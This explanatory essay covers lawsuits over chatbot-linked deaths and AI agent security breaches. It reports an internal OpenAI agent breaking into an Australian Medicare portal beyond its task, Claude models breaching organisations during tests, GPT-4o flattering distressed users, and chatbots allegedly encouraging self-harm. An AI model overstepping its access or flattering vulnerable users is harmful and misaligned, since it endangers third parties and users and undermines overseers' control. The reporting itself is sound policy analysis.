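A subpoenaed engineer can tell Congress what an AI company knew about a danger, but she may not be able to name anyone the danger has hurt. Families who have been suing AI companies since 2024 can name relatives, many of them teenagers, who died after months of talking to chatbots. Their lawsuits have the kind of named victims and written records that helped critics of Ford and Meta. But the lawsuits concern products people already use, while AI safety advocates who warn of catastrophe mostly worry about people who have not been harmed yet.

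### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had come to feel in love with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app had drawn him away from his family, and that when he wrote about harming himself, it neither alerted her nor offered him proper help. CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* quotes her telling Congress that she was the first person in the United States to bring such a suit against an AI company.

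Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words, as it protects film dialogue. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the words as speech at that stage and let most of the suit go ahead, including claims about the app's design. Google said Character.AI was a separate company whose models Google had never designed or managed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Both of Character.AI's founders had left Google to start the company and had since returned.

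In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the terms were not available. Garcia may well have done better by settling than by going before a jury, but other critics lost the chance to see the company's internal messages at a trial. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reported that Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, after revenue trouble as well as lawsuits. An American bankruptcy normally freezes private suits against the company, so families with later claims may have to rely on the weaker case against Google.

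Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not careless. They argued that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their lawyers also said that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages but that the conversations had continued.

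OpenAI gave a misuse account in its answer to the court that November. It said that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, to the extent that anything could count as a cause (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*, 2026). It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years. It also said he had broken its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing the safeguards.

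The consent argument is weak, because OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and had no reliable way to check their ages. The argument about his earlier suicidal thoughts is more serious. Jurors have to decide what would have happened without the chatbot. Most of the flight attendants who sued over smoke in aircraft cabins lost on that kind of question, although nobody blamed them for being ill.

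Richard Grimshaw's lawyers had to get Ford's crash tests from Ford, but Adam's father found the conversations on his son's phone. A chat log is a nearly complete record of what the product did. It also includes every time ChatGPT suggested a helpline, so OpenAI can quote it too. But the log doesn't show why managers set the safeguards where they did, so the families still need discovery.

### The cases that followed

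In February 2026 a San Francisco court agreed to handle twelve suits against OpenAI together, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among those proposed for the group. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Law firms that work together can split the cost of getting documents, which smokers' lawyers could rarely afford on their own.

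The allegations in the pending cases are unproven. These are the main ones:

| Who was harmed | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | ChatGPT encouraged his suicide | Pending in San Francisco |
| Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself | ChatGPT worsened his mental illness | One suit over her death, another over his |
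| Tiru Chabba, killed in a shooting at Florida State University | ChatGPT failed to recognise the gunman as a threat | Pending |
| Survivors of a school shooting in Canada | ChatGPT helped the killer to plan | A further 30 suits in September |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT persuaded him that life was suffering | Filed in October |
| Bowen Wan, 31, who had epilepsy | ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medicine | Filed in October |
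| A 13-year-old girl | Google's Gemini helped her to plan suicide | Reported in November |

The two suits over the deaths of Adams and Soelberg draw on the same chatbot conversations, but jurors may see the victims very differently. Adams had never used the chatbot, while Soelberg, her son, had killed her. The suit over her death is in state court, and the suit over his is in federal court, where a judge refused to put it on hold, the Daily Journal (2026) reports. Cases like hers avoid the misuse account because the victim never used the product, but they give jurors a human killer to blame first.

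Bowen Wan's parents have the most developed argument about a remedy. Under OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice has less authority. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," the parents' lawyers wrote, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The copyright rule serves the same purpose here as the $1 plastic baffle did in the Pinto case, since the company had a fix and used it elsewhere.

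The comparison is imperfect because a program can check a reply against a known book far more easily than it can judge whether advice about a drug is dangerous for one patient. OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and a blanket refusal would deny many of them useful answers. OpenAI's actual reply to the Wans was that it had since withdrawn the model, GPT-4o. This "we have changed" defence doesn't explain why the rule was missing while she was using the model.

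### How far the deaths support warnings of catastrophe

A jury that found against OpenAI in the Raine case would be deciding about a product, a boy and a set of safeguards. It would not have to believe anything about superhuman AI. The two counterframes look like this:

| | Families | Advocates who warn of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A product harms people who confide in it | Future systems could kill many people or escape control |
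| Cause | Design that favours long, agreeable conversations | A race to build systems that nobody can reliably control |
| Judgement | The company put use ahead of safety | Companies are gambling with other people's lives |
| Remedy | Age limits, crisis safeguards, damages | Outside testing, tight security, a slower pace |

A company could adopt every remedy in the first column without addressing anything in the second. Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended conversations in late 2025. The ban dealt with much of what Garcia had complained about, but it did not affect whether an AI agent might hack into a hospital.

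The causes do overlap. OpenAI once had to correct GPT-4o for flattering its users, and many of the lawsuits are about that behavior. OpenAI wanted a model that people liked, trained it partly on their approval, and got one that agreed with people in distress. Safety researchers fear the same kind of mistake in much more capable systems. The families also complain that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests, and a rule requiring proper testing before release would serve both groups.

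### Joining the two causes or keeping them apart

Some people already treat them as one cause. When the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib suit and two others, Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer on those two, said the cases were further evidence that "the AI arms race must be stopped". The Center for Humane Technology, which warns about that race, gave expert help in Garcia's case. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has sponsored one bill to keep AI companions away from minors and another to make developers submit advanced systems for federal evaluation.

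The main argument for joining the families is that their cases concern more people and attract more attention. Nearly a third of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots every day, so many parents have a child who uses one, while few people have an AI agent that could attack a network. The families can also sue, which people who fear a future catastrophe usually can't, and their lawyers may obtain documents about testing that are useful to everyone.

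Mathias Habib's father, Charbel, took a different position. In the same announcement, he said that AI would help to cure cancer and raise productivity, but that none of this happens in a chat with a 15-year-old. He wants OpenAI to stop talking to children, but he did not criticize AI as a whole. An advocate who cited his son's death to support halting AI research would be using it for a purpose the father has not endorsed.

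Others have wanted to keep the causes apart because they distrust warnings of catastrophe. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that talk of hypothetical future risks drew attention away from the harm companies were already doing. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a test of that idea, based on three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. Reading headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe, but no less about present harms. The experiments measured concern just after reading, though, and warnings about catastrophe may still take legislators' time away from present harms.

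Politicians can also grant protections for children while refusing the other measures AI safety advocates want. In December 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but not those on child safety. A month later OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, merged their rival California ballot proposals on children and AI. Advocates who had relied only on parents to make their case would have gained little from either step.

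The two groups would probably do better to campaign for the same remedies than to cite the same victims. Both can ask for tests before release, prompt reports of incidents and protection for staff who speak up, without having to claim that a teenager's death proves more than it does.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

AI safety advocates have incidents that are much closer to their own warnings. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It was an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of the public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts about the case, from which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline:

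- 19 June: the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August: OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, after reviewing billions of test and training runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: agency staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox.
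- 15 September: they confirmed that the portal had the weakness.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the break-in, which it had known about for at least 29 days. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the subject did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

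Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"* reports his explanation that staff had treated the break-in as a technical problem and tried to reach technical counterparts. He said OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, which had let it tell the state of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. This is a plausible inadvertent story, but it doesn't explain why the technical staff took four weeks to send an email.

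Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found nothing like the Australian cases. But Anthropic had disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. At one point, software that a Claude model had planted ran on 15 systems.

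On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted every recommendation of a government review. Companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, and a new regulator could fine them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* adds that they would have to let outsiders evaluate their models. The government is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system, and plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

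Albanese's push for AI rules began before the public heard about the Medicare break-in. He had announced an Office of AI and national AI standards on 15 July, more than two months earlier (Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*). *When rogue AI agent 'scaled a fence', it reinforced Albanese's case* (Grattan, 2026) argues that the incident strengthened his case for tough rules, and quotes a government insider who called it a real-life example of a science fiction scenario. The Pinto story was similar, in that Mark Dowie's article reached a regulator who already wanted to act. The bill is not yet law, and the companies will have a say in its details.

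### Why nobody became the face of the breaches

OpenAI said in its email that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. If that is right, no Australian can say that the agent read their medical history. Albanese himself called the direct effects "minor", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

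A worse breach would have produced victims. In 2022 criminals stole the data of 9.7 million customers of Medibank, an Australian health insurer, and published some people's records of abortions and drug treatment. Within weeks of this theft and another large one at the phone company Optus, Parliament sharply raised the penalties for privacy breaches.

The organisations that the agents attacked are also hard to present as victims. Services Australia had an insecure portal and an inbox that staff checked once a day, so reporters could blame it too, much as state inspectors shared the blame for the Hamlet factory fire. Companies often don't want their customers to hear that their systems have failed. Hugging Face did announce its own break-in, but few people feel sorry for a technology firm.

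Critics don't need a sympathetic individual if the law punishes the company's conduct directly. In New Mexico's Cambridge Analytica suit, which was separate from its child-safety case, the judge penalised Meta for misleading statements about privacy. A duty to report incidents could work the same way, since a regulator would only have to prove what the company knew and when it sent its report. In October OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to tell victims, and that they would welcome a law. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it mostly defines these by death, injury or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so the Medicare break-in would probably not have counted.

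### What reporters found

Companies announced the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins themselves, though late. Reporters have added the most when a company had said nothing about its choices.

The clearest example is the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Within weeks the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI staff had reviewed the killer's account the previous June because of its violent content. Some had wanted to tell the Canadian police. Managers decided that the account did not meet the company's threshold for a referral, and OpenAI banned it without calling them. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) describes the survivors' later suits. Their lawyers can now argue that OpenAI had a warning and chose not to pass it on. OpenAI can reply that it sees many violent messages and would report innocent people if it set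 the threshold much lower. The case comes closer than the emails about monitoring to connecting employees' advice with a later harm, though the advice concerned a customer and not a dangerous model.

Reporters also read records that families have but can't easily present. The *New York Times* went through Bowen Wan's chat history and found that she had expressed concern about coming off her medicine at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). Like Ford's $11 in the Pinto case, that number is easy to remember but omits context, including how ChatGPT replied each time.

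In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, who had led the Facebook Files at the *Journal*, reported Meta's internal rules for its chatbots and the death of Thongbue Wongbandue. Wongbandue was a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose mind had been failing since a stroke. A flirtatious Meta chatbot gave him an address in New York, and he fell on his way to meet it. Horwitz had the victim and the internal rules in the same week, whereas Dowie had to collect files from lawyers for months to get both a victim and a document.

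Smaller outlets have mattered too. Maggie Harrison Dupré of Futurism, a technology news site, reported in 2024 on Character.AI chatbots that encouraged eating disorders and others that imitated school shooters. She looked back on that work in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026). She could investigate the chatbots by opening an account and talking to them, as anyone could. Outsiders can't do that with unreleased models, and the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved such models.

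### Who pays for the reporting

The large newspapers and agencies fund most of this work themselves, and philanthropy pays for some of the rest. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, places fellows in newsrooms and helps pay them. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism charity, has run a fellowship on AI accountability since 2022.

Tarbell gets some of its money from donors worried about catastrophic AI risk, including the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised the 2023 call for a pause. OpenAI reportedly complained to NBC News about a reporter whose post Tarbell was supporting, arguing that the donors had taken sides. Tarbell says its donors have no influence over what its fellows write.

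OpenAI's complaint is a serious one, because readers who learn late that a campaign group's donor helped to pay a reporter may discount an accurate story, just as NBC's rocket motors discredited the case against GM's pickups. Newsrooms can reduce that risk by disclosing the funding in the article itself. *Mother Jones* relied partly on donations when it investigated Ford, and commercial publishers have interests too. News Corp, which owns the *Journal*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the *Journal* valued at more than $250 million over five years, while the *New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright. Both papers have published damaging stories about the company.

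The difficulty of the subject probably limits reporters more than funding does. A reporter can explain a chat log to any reader, but needs months of training to judge whether a test of a model was sound. Without that training, the easiest story to write about catastrophic risk is that a well-known person predicts it.

### Officials who act and officials who don't

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children from companion chatbots. A year later an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

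Hawley chaired the September 2025 Senate hearing where Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified. In September 2026 he opened an inquiry into OpenAI over Hugging Face, Axios reported. He will lose his subcommittee chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January, as Henry Waxman lost his after the 1994 election. But Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who co-sponsored both of Hawley's AI bills, will be in the majority.

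States have gone further. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman, according to a CBS News video that accompanies *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026). A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. It lets an injured user claim $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater, so a family could win damages without proving how much harm the chatbot did. Companies are fighting other state laws in court. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued in November to block a California law on children and social media addiction. It also reports the suit over Gemini and the 13-year-old.

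The White House has been much less willing to compel anyone. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That day he and the heads of six technology companies signed their accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord. If a developer broke its promise, critics could publicise the breach, but the developer would owe no penalty unless a regulator could show that the promise had deceived the public.

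### What the public wants

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, and that about two-thirds thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. Both surveys were conducted before the summer's break-ins became public.

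People who favour a rule in a telephone survey may not care enough to vote on it, and legislators have learned to tell the difference. Congress failed to agree on a bill to protect children online even though Americans supported protecting them by large margins. Poll questions measure worry, which is easier to find than blame. Juries have measured blame more exactly than polls have. After weeks of evidence about one young woman and two companies, jurors in the Los Angeles social media trial assigned 70% of the responsibility for Kaley's harm to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Nobody has yet asked a jury to decide how much responsibility a chatbot's maker bears for a teenager's death, or a company bears for its agent breaking into a government website.
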